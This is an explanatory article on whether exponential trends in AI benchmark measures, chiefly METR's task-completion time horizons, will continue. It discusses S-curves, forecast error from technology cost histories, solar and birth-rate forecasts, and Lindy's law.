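# Exponential trends in language model benchmarks: short-run continuation and sustained compounding

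## Benchmark scores, time horizons and growth curves

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a computer program that learns from very large amounts of text and then produces text of its own. Researchers compare these models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. On some measures built from benchmarks, the ability of the best models has grown by a roughly constant percentage per month since 2019. This growth is exponential, and if it continues for long enough, it turns small quantities into enormous ones. How much to expect from it depends first on which measure is growing, because the most common kind of benchmark score cannot grow exponentially for long.

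### Why percentage scores run out of room

Most benchmarks report the share of tasks that a model gets right, so scores cannot exceed 100%. A score that starts at 10% and doubles every year reaches 80% after three years and cannot double again. A score of s% can double log₂(100/s) times before reaching 100%, which is about 3.3 times from 10% and once from 50%.

The usable range of a benchmark score is often narrower than 0 to 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that random guessing earns about 25% on a test with four answer options, and that errors in the test can keep scores below 100%. Between those limits, scores tend to follow an S-curve over time. They barely move while the test is too hard, climb quickly once models can do some of it, and level off when only a few tasks remain unsolved. Most benchmarks saturate within years of their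 release, and some within months.

Researchers learn little from scores at either end of the S-curve. Ho and colleagues note that OpenAI's early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, even though GPT-2 is much better than GPT. On WinoGrande, an easy test of common sense, the far later models o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right. So a score that flattens near 95% is weak evidence that models have stopped improving, since the test may have no hard questions left. *Interpreting the METR time horizons post* adds that forecasters cannot extrapolate scores on a test that would challenge the models of 2035, because nobody has written that test yet.

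### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, avoided the 100% ceiling on benchmark scores by measuring models' abilities in units of time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled human. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human expert working time, at which METR predicts the model will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. A time horizon has no maximum, so it can grow from seconds to hours to months.

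The estimate begins with a collection of tasks, 170 in the first version, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest, such as picking out which of four file names belongs to a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes, and one of the long tasks, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes eight hours. Software scores every attempt.

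METR then pays professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks and times them. For the first version, they made more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so if one expert needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. If no expert finished or tried a task, METR estimates its length. This matters most for the longest tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR's January 2026 revision, has 228 tasks, of which 31 take eight hours or more, and only five of those 31 have human timings.

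Next the model attempts each task several times, typically eight, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer, and METR describes the decline with a logistic curve:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the probability that the model completes the task, and t is the length of the task in human time. The function σ turns any number into a probability. The model's 50% time horizon is h, and β sets how steeply its probability of success falls as tasks get longer. The fitted values of h and β are those that make the observed passes and failures most probable. Similar tasks get less weight, so that a large family of them cannot dominate the result.

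Why h is the 50% point is easy to check. When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, t equals h, the bracket is zero, and σ(0) is one half. For other lengths it helps to rewrite the formula in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β

A model with a 50% time horizon of one hour and a β of 1 has odds of one to two on a two-hour task, so it succeeds a third of the time. It succeeds one time in nine on an eight-hour task and 80% of the time on a 15-minute task, so its 80% time horizon is 15 minutes. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the 80% horizon as h × (1/4)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β between about 0.8 and 1.

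According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model can work unattended. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and a model's results on individual tasks can differ greatly from it. METR put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at about 2 hours 17 minutes and looked at its results on tasks of roughly that length, between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

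Kwa and colleagues estimated the growth trend in a second, separate step, by plotting the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fitting a straight line. The horizon had doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval from 166 to 240 days. The end points alone give a similar rate. The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3, released in April 2025. That is a factor of 3,300, or nearly twelve doublings in a little over six years. Release dates play no part in estimating the horizons themselves, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026) stress in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, so METR's estimates did not assume exponential growth.

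Individual time-horizon estimates are much less certain than the trend line. METR's January 2026 estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. But much of this error is shared across models, since an unusually easy set of tasks raises every horizon, so Kwa and colleagues trusted the slope more than any single horizon. Although time horizons have no upper limit, any particular set of tasks can only measure them up to a point. METR called estimates above 16 hours unreliable on the 228-task version. Its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November 2026. It added far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

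### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the AI research group Epoch AI, combines results from dozens of benchmarks into one score per model on an open-ended scale. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet is set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When Epoch AI launched the index, a five-point increase corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon, so a steady rise in the index corresponds to exponential growth in task length.

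The arithmetic behind the index also makes it plain why steady progress looks like an S on a single test. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses a logistic formula much like METR's, with the difficulty of a whole benchmark in place of the length of a task. On ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles, the expected score is 25% for a model at 140 points, 48% at 145 and 72% at 150. Carry the formula on and a model at 155 should score about 88%, and one at 160 about 95%. Every step is five points, yet the gain in percentage score shrinks from 24 to 7. A reader who saw only the ARC-AGI scores would conclude that progress was petering out. (Whether five points, or one doubling of the horizon, always stands for the same amount of ability is another matter, and *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that it does not.)

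### Four kinds of growth

Arguments about the trend are mostly about which curve it follows. In the formulas below, y is the growing quantity, y₀ is its starting value and n is the time since the start.

| Growth | Formula | On an ordinary scale | On a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | y = y₀ + c·n | Straight line | Rises, but ever more gently |
| Exponential | y = y₀ · 2^(n/d) | Ever steeper curve | Straight line |
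| Superexponential (hyperbolic case) | y = y₀ · N/(N − n) | Steepens without limit as n nears N | Bends upward |
| Logistic | y = K/(1 + e^(−r(n − m))) | S-curve that levels off at K | Nearly straight, then bends over to flat |

On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal multiples rather than equal amounts, so the step from one minute to ten is as tall as the step from ten minutes to a hundred. People who study exponential trends nearly always use this scale because any change in the growth rate appears as a bend. On an ordinary scale, every exponential curve looks flat for most of its length and then seems to shoot up near the end, whatever period the graph covers.

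Linear growth adds a constant amount, c, in every period, while exponential growth multiplies the quantity by a constant factor. The doubling time, d, is how long the quantity takes to double at its current growth rate.

In superexponential growth, the percentage growth rate rises, so doubling times shorten. The hyperbolic formula is an extreme case. If N is 24 months, the first three doublings take 12, 6 and 3 months, and the formula reaches infinity at month 24, which no real quantity can do. Milder versions, in which each doubling takes slightly less time than the last, are more plausible and much harder to distinguish from a plain exponential. For models released up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted the time horizons much better than a straight line or a hyperbola.

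The logistic curve is the standard formula for an S-curve. K is the ceiling, r is the growth rate at the start, and m is the date of the inflection point, where the quantity reaches half its ceiling and absolute gains per month peak. The percentage growth rate at any moment is r(1 − y/K), where y is the current value. At 1% of the ceiling, growth runs at 99% of its original rate, and an observer would see no difference from an exponential. The rate has halved by the time the quantity reaches half its ceiling.

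Suppose a time horizon starts at one hour and grows for four of its original doubling times. An exponential takes it to 16 hours, a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1,600 hours to 15.9, and one with a ceiling of 160 hours to 14.6. If measurements may be off by a factor of two in either direction, nobody could tell these curves apart, though the two ceilings differ tenfold. METR gives this as a reason for not fitting a logistic trend to its data. When the data cover only the early part of the curve, small changes in them produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

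METR estimates a model's time horizon by fitting a logistic curve to that model's success rate across tasks of different lengths. This is different from a logistic growth curve, which describes change over calendar time, so METR's method does not assume that horizons will ever level off.

### From doubling times to yearly multiples

A quantity that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) per year. A seven-month doubling time gives a yearly factor of about 3.3. A four-month doubling time, close to what METR measured for models released since 2023, gives a factor of 8. Growing tenfold in a year requires a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Over five years, a seven-month doubling time multiplies the starting value by about 380, and a four-month one by nearly 33,000.

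The trend therefore raises two questions that are easily confused. The first is whether it will continue over the next year or two. At a doubling time of seven months, two more years bring between three and four doublings, and a time horizon of one hour grows to about eleven hours. The second is whether this short-run growth would amount to compounding, meaning growth at a constant percentage rate that lasts for many doublings. Ten doublings at the same pace take almost six years and turn one hour into 1,024 hours, which is about six months of full-time work.

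## The case for extending a steady trend over the next year or two

A persistence forecast assumes that the recent growth rate will continue unchanged. Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, argued for one in a widely read September 2025 essay, *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*.

The "again" in the essay's title refers to Covid-19. Schrittwieser writes that in the early weeks of the pandemic, politicians, journalists and most commentators treated a global outbreak as a remote possibility, long after anyone could have predicted it by extending the growth in cases. He sees the same mistake in people who catch a model in an error and conclude that it will never do the job, or who notice little difference between two successive models and conclude that progress has stopped. Covid cases did stop growing exponentially, as cases do in every epidemic. But someone deciding in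 late February 2020 what to do in March needed to know the growth rate much more than the level at which growth would stop.

One of the two evaluations Schrittwieser uses is METR's trend in time horizons, which METR had drawn through models up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That model could do tasks of about an hour. By the time of the essay it was seven months old, exactly one doubling time, so the trend implied that the newest models should manage about two hours. They did slightly better, in an out-of-sample test that covered only those seven months.

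The other evaluation, OpenAI's GDPval, addresses the objection that software tasks are weak evidence about the rest of the economy. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in nine industries, written by professionals with an average of 14 years of experience. Graders compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. OpenAI's models improved steadily up to GPT-5, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came close to matching the professionals. GDPval supports the argument less well than METR's data do, because its results covered little more than a year of models and a win rate cannot exceed 100%.

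Schrittwieser predicted from these trends that models would work autonomously for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026, and that at least one model would match human experts across many industries before the end of that year. He expected models to frequently outperform experts on many tasks by the end of 2027.

Schrittwieser calls this a relatively conservative extrapolation, which is nearly right for the eight-hour day. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, so reaching eight hours takes 1.8 more doublings. Doing that by the end of June 2026 requires a doubling time of six months, which is slightly faster than METR's long-run trend but much slower than the four-month pace since 2023. The forecast is imprecise, however, because Schrittwieser gives no success rate and does not say whether the eight hours are a human's working time or the model's.

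### Why would it slow down now?

Schrittwieser writes that "it would be extremely surprising if these improvements suddenly stopped". Scott Alexander gives an argument for this intuition in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a May 2026 essay on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. (A sigmoid is an S-curve.) Alexander accepts that every exponential eventually flattens, but this does not establish whether the flattening will start next year or in fifteen years.

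Alexander therefore argues that people who say AI will never reach some worrying level need to justify that claim. If they think they understand what drives progress, they should produce a model of it, with figures for data centre construction and better algorithms, and explain where existing models go wrong. If they treat AI as a black box, they should explain why they reject Lindy's law, the usual default for mysterious trends, under which a trend lasts on average about as long again as it already has.

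A forecast that a trend will continue assumes that whatever has been driving the growth will keep driving it, and arguing about who bears the burden of proof can't settle whether that is right. But forecasting a break within the next year requires a reason to expect one that soon. Suppose someone is certain that the trend will break within ten years but has no idea when, and so assigns a 10% chance to each year. They should still give the trend a 90% chance of surviving the next year and an 80% chance of surviving the next two, though only a 50% chance of surviving five.

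The argument doesn't explain why the line is straight. *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, a combative post against forecasts of very fast AI progress, complains that people want to justify these forecasts with a "straight-lines-on-graphs argument", and adds that this is "pretty much all we've got". A note later added to the post, dated 2026, begins "It looks like I was wrong!" One way to judge such arguments is to see how well straight lines have predicted progress in other technologies.

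### The trend as a random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, did this for the costs of dozens of products. They began by restating exponential change in a form that allows for bad luck. Let y be the logarithm of the quantity, so that exponential growth is a straight line. Then

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Each year y changes by a fixed amount μ, the drift, plus a random shock n(t) with standard deviation K. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. The more familiar method, fitting a line through all the points, treats each departure from the line as temporary. In a random walk, shocks accumulate, so a good year raises y in every later year, and a forecast starts from the latest value instead of returning to the old line. Farmer and Lafond found that forecasting from the latest value was more accurate on average, especially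 over short periods.

(For time horizons the choice is less clear. A forecast that starts from the latest model carries forward the whole error in that model's estimate, while a line through many models averages much of it away.)

To forecast τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond take the latest value and add τ times the average yearly change over the last m years. The forecast has two sources of error. Each future year brings an unforeseeable shock with variance K², and τ independent shocks have a total variance of τK². The estimated drift is also slightly wrong. As an average of m noisy changes it has a variance of K²/m, and the forecast multiplies the mistake by τ, which adds τ²K²/m. Together:

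expected squared error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

Estimating K from the same data multiplies the squared error, in units of the estimated K², by (m − 1)/(m − 3). This factor is the same at every horizon, so it cancels in the ratio of the five-year error to the one-year error.

If progress follows a steady trend with independent yearly shocks, the variance of the forecast error τ years ahead is proportional to τ + τ²/m, where m is the number of yearly steps in the data. The first term comes from future shocks and the second from error in the estimated trend. METR's original series, from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, has about six yearly steps. With m = 6, the typical error at two years is only 1.5 times the one-year error, but at five years it is 2.8 times as large. Future shocks contribute more to the variance than trend error does until the forecast reaches further ahead than the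 data reach back.

### The test on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 cost series, including transistors, solar modules, DNA sequencing, beer and many industrial chemicals. They kept the 53 that showed a statistically significant improvement. Costs fell at very different rates: about 39% a year for transistors, about 10% for solar modules and 2% for milk.

They tested the method on past data. For each technology and each possible starting year, they estimated the drift from the five most recent yearly changes, forecast the cost up to 20 years ahead, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. This gave 6,391 forecasts. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula implies, but squared errors were about twice as large as it predicts. They attribute the larger errors to correlation between shocks, since a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another.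 They extended the model so that a fraction θ of each shock carries over into the following year, and θ = 0.63 matched the errors well.

With a six-year record, correlated shocks increase the error of distant forecasts relative to that of near ones. The figures below come from the two versions of the formula, with the one-year error set to 1 in each column.

| Years ahead | Independent shocks | Correlated shocks (θ = 0.63) |
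|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 4.8 | 6.3 |

These errors are in the logarithm, so they compound on the original scale. If a one-year forecast is typically off by a factor of 1.5, the right-hand column implies that a two-year forecast is typically off by a factor of about 2.1 and a five-year forecast by about 4.4.

The most useful result for extending a trend is that Farmer and Lafond detected no tendency for progress to fall short of the forecast up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than predicted, though they had far less data at those distances. Trends sometimes broke, but not often or badly enough to undermine the method. Errors also shrank with longer records, as m rose from 4 to 16.

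This record supports persistence less strongly than it appears to, for two reasons. First, Farmer and Lafond chose their 53 technologies by looking at each complete series, including the years they withheld from their forecasts, so they were likely to exclude a product whose cost fell for a decade and then climbed back. Second, they measured the cost of making a product, while a time horizon measures what a product can do, and nobody has run the same test on a large collection of ability measures.

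In their data, technologies that improved faster also improved more erratically, with K roughly equal to 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. A seven-month doubling time is a yearly rate of 1.19 in natural logarithms, which is above the fastest case in the data, DNA sequencing at 0.84. Extrapolating the relationship to 1.19 gives a K of about 0.92. With a six-year record, the typical error would then be a factor of 2.7 after one year and 6 after two, while the trend predicts growth by factors of 3.3 and 11. If time horizons behave like those costs, they will probably grow over the next two years, but the trend gives only a rough estimate of how much.

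*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based only on time trends with forecasts based on cumulative production, which assume that costs fall as manufacturers gain experience. The production-based forecasts were only slightly better, and when one method missed badly, the other usually missed in the same direction. This gives some support to extrapolating a trend without knowing its cause. But the two methods make nearly the same forecast when production grows exponentially, so their similar accuracy doesn't show what would happen to costs if production stopped growing.

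### Why a good fit proves little

A series that has risen a long way will almost always have a high R², the share of the variation in the data that the fitted line accounts for, where 1 is a perfect fit. Most of the variation is the difference between early low values and late high ones, and nearly any rising line captures that. This matters because people often defend a trend by pointing out how closely the line fits the data.

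A straight line fitted to the logarithm of a logistic curve can have a high R² even after growth has slowed substantially. With eleven evenly spaced values covering ten of the curve's original doubling times and ending at the inflection point, R² is 0.996, yet the percentage growth rate has already halved by the last point. A high R² is therefore not enough reason to extend the line with confidence.

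One reason Farmer and Lafond give for testing forecasts instead of fits is that a curve with enough adjustable parameters can match past data closely and still predict badly. Testing a forecast means comparing it with data that weren't used to make it.

### Solar power and birth rates

Alexander's essay adds cases in which experts kept predicting a flattening that did not come. The best known concerns the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy and publishes a *World Energy Outlook* every year. The energy researcher Jonathan Koomey, in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, describes a chart by Auke Hoekstra that compares the agency's solar projections with actual installations. In each edition, the IEA raised the starting point to match the latest installations and then projected a roughly flat line. It did much the same for renewables as a whole.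 According to Carbon Brief's *How have IEA renewable forecasts changed?*, the world added a record 153 gigawatts (GW) of renewable capacity in 2015, and the agency then forecast additions of 148 GW for 2016, 134 for 2017 and 131 for 2018. The IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) reports that the world added 800 GW in 2025, the 23rd record year in a row, and that more than three-quarters of it was solar.

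In the IEA's defence, its main projection assumed that governments would keep their current policies, so it wasn't strictly a prediction. Koomey answers that the flat line still made no sense. If policy had driven the growth and stayed the same, the growth should have continued. The cost of solar modules had also fallen by 20–25% with every doubling of cumulative production, so two more decades of installations at a steady 100 GW a year would have made them much cheaper, which should have attracted more buyers.

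However, Alexander overstates the opposing case when he writes that solar deployment "grows at the same rate" every year. According to figures from the industry group SolarPower Europe in pv magazine's *Global solar additions reached 664 GW in 2025* (2026), the annual market grew by 85% in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 12% in 2025. The IEA's critics were right that installations would keep rising, but extrapolating the 2023 growth rate would have given a forecast of more than 1,500 GW for 2025, over twice the actual 664 GW.

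Long extrapolations of solar also did badly. Farmer and Lafond remarked in passing that solar would supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027 if its historical trend continued. In 2024 it supplied about 7% of the world's electricity and a much smaller share of its total energy.

UN forecasters have also been too quick to predict that falling birth rates would slow or reverse. Do the Math's *Whiff After Whiff* (2024) compares United Nations projections made between 2010 and 2022 with the total fertility rate, the average number of children per woman at current birth rates. South Korea's rate fell from 1.22 in 2010 to 0.91 in 2019, while successive projections showed it rising almost at once. Finland's fell from 1.86 to 1.36 over the same years, also despite repeated forecasts of recovery. India's rate declined smoothly, but the UN still expected the decline to slow sooner than it did.

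But the post mostly covers countries chosen because their fertility rates had fallen furthest, where a forecast of flattening was bound to look worst. A commenter with a paper on the subject points out that fertility fell by less than the UN had expected in most of the countries that will have the most future births. In South Korea, a forecast of continued decline has since proved wrong too. The country's statistics office forecast a drop from 0.78 in 2022 to 0.65 in 2025, according to CNN's *South Korea to see population plummet to 1970s levels, government says*, but the rate rose slightly in 2024, according to Jamie (2026), in *From ‘Two is Enough’ to ‘Please Have One’*. The UN, which had long wrongly predicted a rebound, still assumes one from a low of about 0.7, according to Our World in Data's *South Korea’s population is set to shrink*, and this time it may be right.

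### When the curve did flatten

Alexander's counterexample is the air speed record. It climbed for decades as engineers moved from propellers to jets and then to faster jets, with each kind of engine improving until it neared its limit and another replaced it. The last kind reached about 3,500 km/h in 1976, when an American SR-71 reconnaissance plane set the record that still stands. Faster flight was physically possible, since the rocket-powered X-15, launched in mid-air from a bomber, had flown at twice that speed in 1967. But there was very little reason to build a faster jet, and no government or company wanted to pay for one.

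A forecaster who extended the curve in 1976 would have been wrong within a year or two and stayed wrong for half a century. But, as Alexander says, a good engineer could have worked out the engines' limit, and a good economist could have seen that nobody would fund the next kind of engine.

Solar power is now partly an example of a stalled trend, like the air speed record. The IEA expects the world to install 547 GW in 2026, down from 634 GW in 2025 (its figure for that year is lower than SolarPower Europe's). This would be the first fall in more than a decade, writes Øvrebø (2026) in *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft*. The main cause is China, which changed its rules in 2025 so that solar and wind producers must sell on the open market, at far lower prices than before. *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters* (Joule Post, 2026) reports that BloombergNEF expects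 Chinese installations to drop by 37%, from 383 to 243 GW. It also describes a glut of midday power spreading from Asia to Brazil and much of Europe. The IEA again forecasts nearly flat annual installations to 2031, with a total that averages about 600 GW a year, based on the figure in Touriño Jacobo (2026), *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*.

The flat line of 2026 resembles the ones on Hoekstra's chart, but it is much better supported. In the 2010s the IEA could point to no constraint that would stop solar from growing in the year of each forecast, and falling costs favored growth. Now the largest market has a change of law with a set date, and prices indicate that the grid cannot absorb much more power at noon. There were comparable warnings for the air speed record in the limits of the engines and the lack of a paying customer. Where forecasts of flattening failed, the forecasters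 mostly relied on a sense that the trend had gone far enough. South Korea's birth rate fits this pattern only loosely, because it turned upward without any obvious limit in view.

So a slowdown forecast deserves weight when it names a constraint, estimates how far away it is, and gives reasons to think it will limit growth within the forecast period. Even then, the timing is hard to predict. In August 2026, BloombergNEF had known about the Chinese reform for a year but was still forecasting 649 GW for 2026. By the end of November, it had cut that forecast to 556 GW.

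## What a random point on an S-curve shows about the next step

A forecaster who cannot name a constraint may still hope to learn something from the shape of the curve. In an online discussion of Schrittwieser's essay, one commenter accepted that AI progress must level off eventually but argued that this hardly affects a short-run forecast. The commenter suggested picking a random point on an S-curve, looking slightly to the right, and asking "what's the most common direction the curve continues?" The implied answer is that the curve usually continues as before, so a trend with a long and regular history probably will too.

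One person replied that an S-curve is mostly flat, with long stretches before and after the climb that people leave off their graphs because they find them boring. Another replied that the question can't be answered without the curve's parameters, and compared it to seeing a coin land heads and asking how it will land next. Who is right depends on how one picks the random point and what "as before" means.

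### The growth rate along the curve

A logistic curve rises at every point, even at 99.9% of its ceiling, where the growth is too slow to notice. If "as before" only means "upward", the commenter's claim is true of every S-curve and doesn't help a forecaster. To be useful, the claim has to be about the growth rate.

The percentage growth rate of a logistic curve is k(1 − p), where k is the initial rate and p is the share of its ceiling the curve has reached. The post *why sigmoids are so hard to predict* uses an epidemic to explain why. Early on, nearly everyone an infected person meets is still healthy, and infections grow exponentially. Once half the population has caught the disease, only half of those meetings can spread it, so infections grow at half the original percentage rate.

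To see how long the slowdown takes, it helps to measure time in underlying doubling times, meaning the doubling time that the curve had at the very start. In the logistic formula, p/(1 − p) equals e^(k(t − m)), where m is the date of the inflection point, so this ratio doubles in every underlying doubling time. At half the ceiling, which is the inflection point, the ratio equals 1. The time left until then is

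underlying doubling times to half the ceiling = log₂((1 − p)/p)

This comes to 3.2 for a curve at 10% of its ceiling and 2 for a curve at 20%.

### Three ways to pick a point

The first assumption is that every moment in time is equally likely. The curve takes 6.3 underlying doubling times to climb from 10% to 90% of its ceiling, but it extends indefinitely in both directions. In a window of 100 doubling times around the inflection point, about 94% of the moments fall on the flat stretches, and a wider window raises that share, so the objection about flatness is correct under this assumption.

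The stretch on the left looks flat on a linear scale, but percentage growth is fastest there. So about half of all moments fall in a period of exponential growth at its full rate from a tiny base, and about half fall in stagnation. In nearly every case, the next step resembles the last one. This supports the commenter's answer, but it gives equally strong support to the forecast that a stalled quantity will stay stalled.

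People who talk about S-curves usually mean the climb, so suppose instead that the point falls at random between 10% and 90% of the ceiling. Half of these moments come after the inflection point, when absolute gains are shrinking, and the percentage growth rate falls throughout the climb. Over the next two underlying doubling times, that rate drops by 23% if the curve starts at 10% of its ceiling, 60% if it starts at 50%, and 73% if it starts at 90%.

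Much also depends on how far "slightly to the right" is. A two-year forecast covers more than half of the climb if the doubling time is seven months (44 months for the whole climb), and almost all of it if the doubling time is four months (25 months).

A third way to pick a random point is to choose only among moments that follow years of roughly constant percentage growth. This comes closest to the position of someone looking at METR's data. On a logistic curve, such moments occur only early on. A quantity that rises from 10% to 90% of its ceiling grows ninefold, or by 3.2 doublings, whereas time horizons had doubled nearly twelve times by April 2025. If time horizons follow a logistic curve at all, most of those doublings happened below 10% of the ceiling.

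The straight record supports the commenter's conclusion that growth will continue, but the random draw adds nothing to that evidence. The request for parameters still needs an answer because a curve at 1% of its ceiling and a curve at 20% can look equally straight.

### How many doublings a steady growth rate supports

On a logistic curve, the amount by which growth has slowed shows how near the curve is to its ceiling. If the latest growth rate shows no difference from the original one, in data good enough to reveal a 20% fall, then the curve has reached at most 20% of its ceiling, and the inflection point is at least two doubling times away at the original growth rate.

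| Largest slowdown the data could hide | Doubling times to the inflection point, at least |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 20% | 2.0 |
| 10% | 3.2 |
| 5% | 4.2 |
| 1% | 6.6 |

Showing that the curve has room for one more doubling takes roughly twice the precision. METR's long-run doubling time is 207 days, with an interval from 166 to 240, so the growth rate could be from 14% below to 25% above the central estimate. A growth rate known to within about 20% supports at most two more doublings, which take 14 months at the seven-month pace and eight months at the four-month pace. To support two full years of doublings, the data would have to rule out a slowdown of 8.5% at the slower pace and 1.5% at the faster one.

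Even two doublings is an overestimate, because nobody can measure a growth rate at an instant. In practice, people average growth over a recent stretch, and that average lags behind the current rate. If growth over the last two underlying doubling times has averaged 20% less than the original rate, the current rate is already 32% below the original, and the inflection point is only about one doubling time away.

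On the other hand, passing the inflection point does not ruin a forecast at once. If a forecaster extends the original growth rate for n underlying doubling times, the forecast is too high by a factor of

1 + p(2ⁿ − 1)

If an S-curve is now at 20% of its ceiling, with a seven-month doubling time, an exponential forecast overshoots it by a factor of about 1.5 after one year, 3 after two years and 77 after five. The one-year error might go unnoticed, since single time-horizon estimates can easily be off by a factor of two. So even when a ceiling five times the current level can't be ruled out, it can be reasonable to forecast that the trend will continue for another year, but not for another five.

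A single logistic curve doesn't fit METR's data. The growth rate of a logistic curve only falls, but METR measured faster growth for models released since 2023 than over the whole period. One explanation is that the trend is made of several S-curves, with a new method taking over as an old one nears its limit, as jets took over from propellers.

If a trend is made up of successive S-curves, each from a new method, the room left on the current curve doesn't show where the whole trend will stop. The trend continues as long as new methods keep arriving, and forecasters have much less evidence for predicting those. A commenter on Alexander's essay gave nails as a cautionary example. A series of new manufacturing methods cut the cost of nails by more than 90%, but no new method has cut it further since the mid-twentieth century.

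### Curves that give no warning

The two-doubling rule relies on the logistic formula, in which damping begins immediately and grows in proportion to p, but real processes don't have to behave that way. *why sigmoids are so hard to predict* draws several S-curves that differ only in their damping. They start with the same value and slope and are nearly indistinguishable for a while, but end up far apart.

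The table below covers four kinds of damping from the post and shows where each curve is when its growth rate has fallen by 20%.

| Damping | Growth rate | Share of ceiling reached | Doubling times left before the inflection point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | k(1 − √p) | 4% | 6 |
| Logistic | k(1 − p) | 20% | 2 |
| Late | k(1 − p²) | 45% | 0.5 |
| Sudden | k up to half the ceiling, then 2k(1 − p) | 60% | Already passed |

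With early damping, a curve whose growth has slowed by 20% is still far below its ceiling, so the logistic rule would be too pessimistic. Sudden damping is more dangerous. Growth stays exponential right up to the inflection point, so no measurement of past growth, however precise, could reveal the coming slowdown. The curve then reaches 90% of its ceiling in 1.6 doubling times, or 11 months at a seven-month doubling time.

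This could happen wherever one factor drives the early growth and another sets the limit. The post's example is the spread of a new product. Early sales come entirely from enthusiasts, and if more cautious buyers behave differently, the early figures contain no information about when or at what level sales will peak.

Forecasters usually can't find an S-curve's ceiling by fitting the curve to data from before growth starts to level off. In *Forecasting s-curves is hard*, Crozier took points along a known S-curve, added random errors, and refitted the curve as more points came in. The fits were very bad during the exponential phase and still wrong with more than 40 points, when growth had become roughly linear. They matched the original curve only after the data began to level off. Real data are harder to fit because they don't come from an exact S-curve. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) reports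 more generally that S-curves often fit past data impressively but tend to predict badly unless the data already span the inflection point.

Crozier advises looking for information about the system itself. Epidemiologists can do this because they know that population size limits how many people a disease can infect. In a simple model, if each case would infect R others in a population with no immunity, the disease starts to recede once a share 1 − 1/R of people are immune, which is two-thirds when R is 3. Epidemiologists can estimate R in the first weeks, long before growth in cases slows. Nobody has an equally good way to estimate the ceiling for AI.

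### Lindy's law and the 22% figure

Alexander's answer to this sort of ignorance is Lindy's law, which doesn't require a ceiling or any particular shape of curve. His Astral Codex Ten essay introduces it with two geysers. One last erupted 100,000 years ago, according to the sign beside it. It is very unlikely to erupt within the hour, because a passer-by would have to arrive at the very end of an extremely long cycle. The other last erupted ten minutes ago, so it is likely to erupt within the hour. Someone who knows nothing else about geysers should expect to wait about as long as the time since the last eruption, with even odds that the wait will be longer or shorter.

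J. Richard Gott, an astrophysicist at Princeton, had turned the underlying argument into a formula. In *A grim reckoning* (1997), Gott recalls visiting the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and wondering how long it would stand. The timing of his visit had no connection to the wall's history, so there was a 50% chance that he had come during the middle half of the wall's life. If he had, the wall would stand for another 2⅔ to 24 years, which is between a third of its age and three times its age. It came down 20 years later. Gott published the method in *Nature* as *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). The Copernican principle is the idea that observers should not assume they occupy a special place.

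Let T be the age of something and x a number of further years. It will last longer than x only if the T years so far make up less than T/(T + x) of its whole life. If the moment of observation is random, that fraction is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so

P(remaining time exceeds x) = T/(T + x)

Alexander counts the current era of AI progress from 2019, so T was seven years when the essay appeared in 2026. The chance that the trend lasts at least two more years is 7/9, so the chance that it ends sooner is about 22%. The median remaining time is another seven years.

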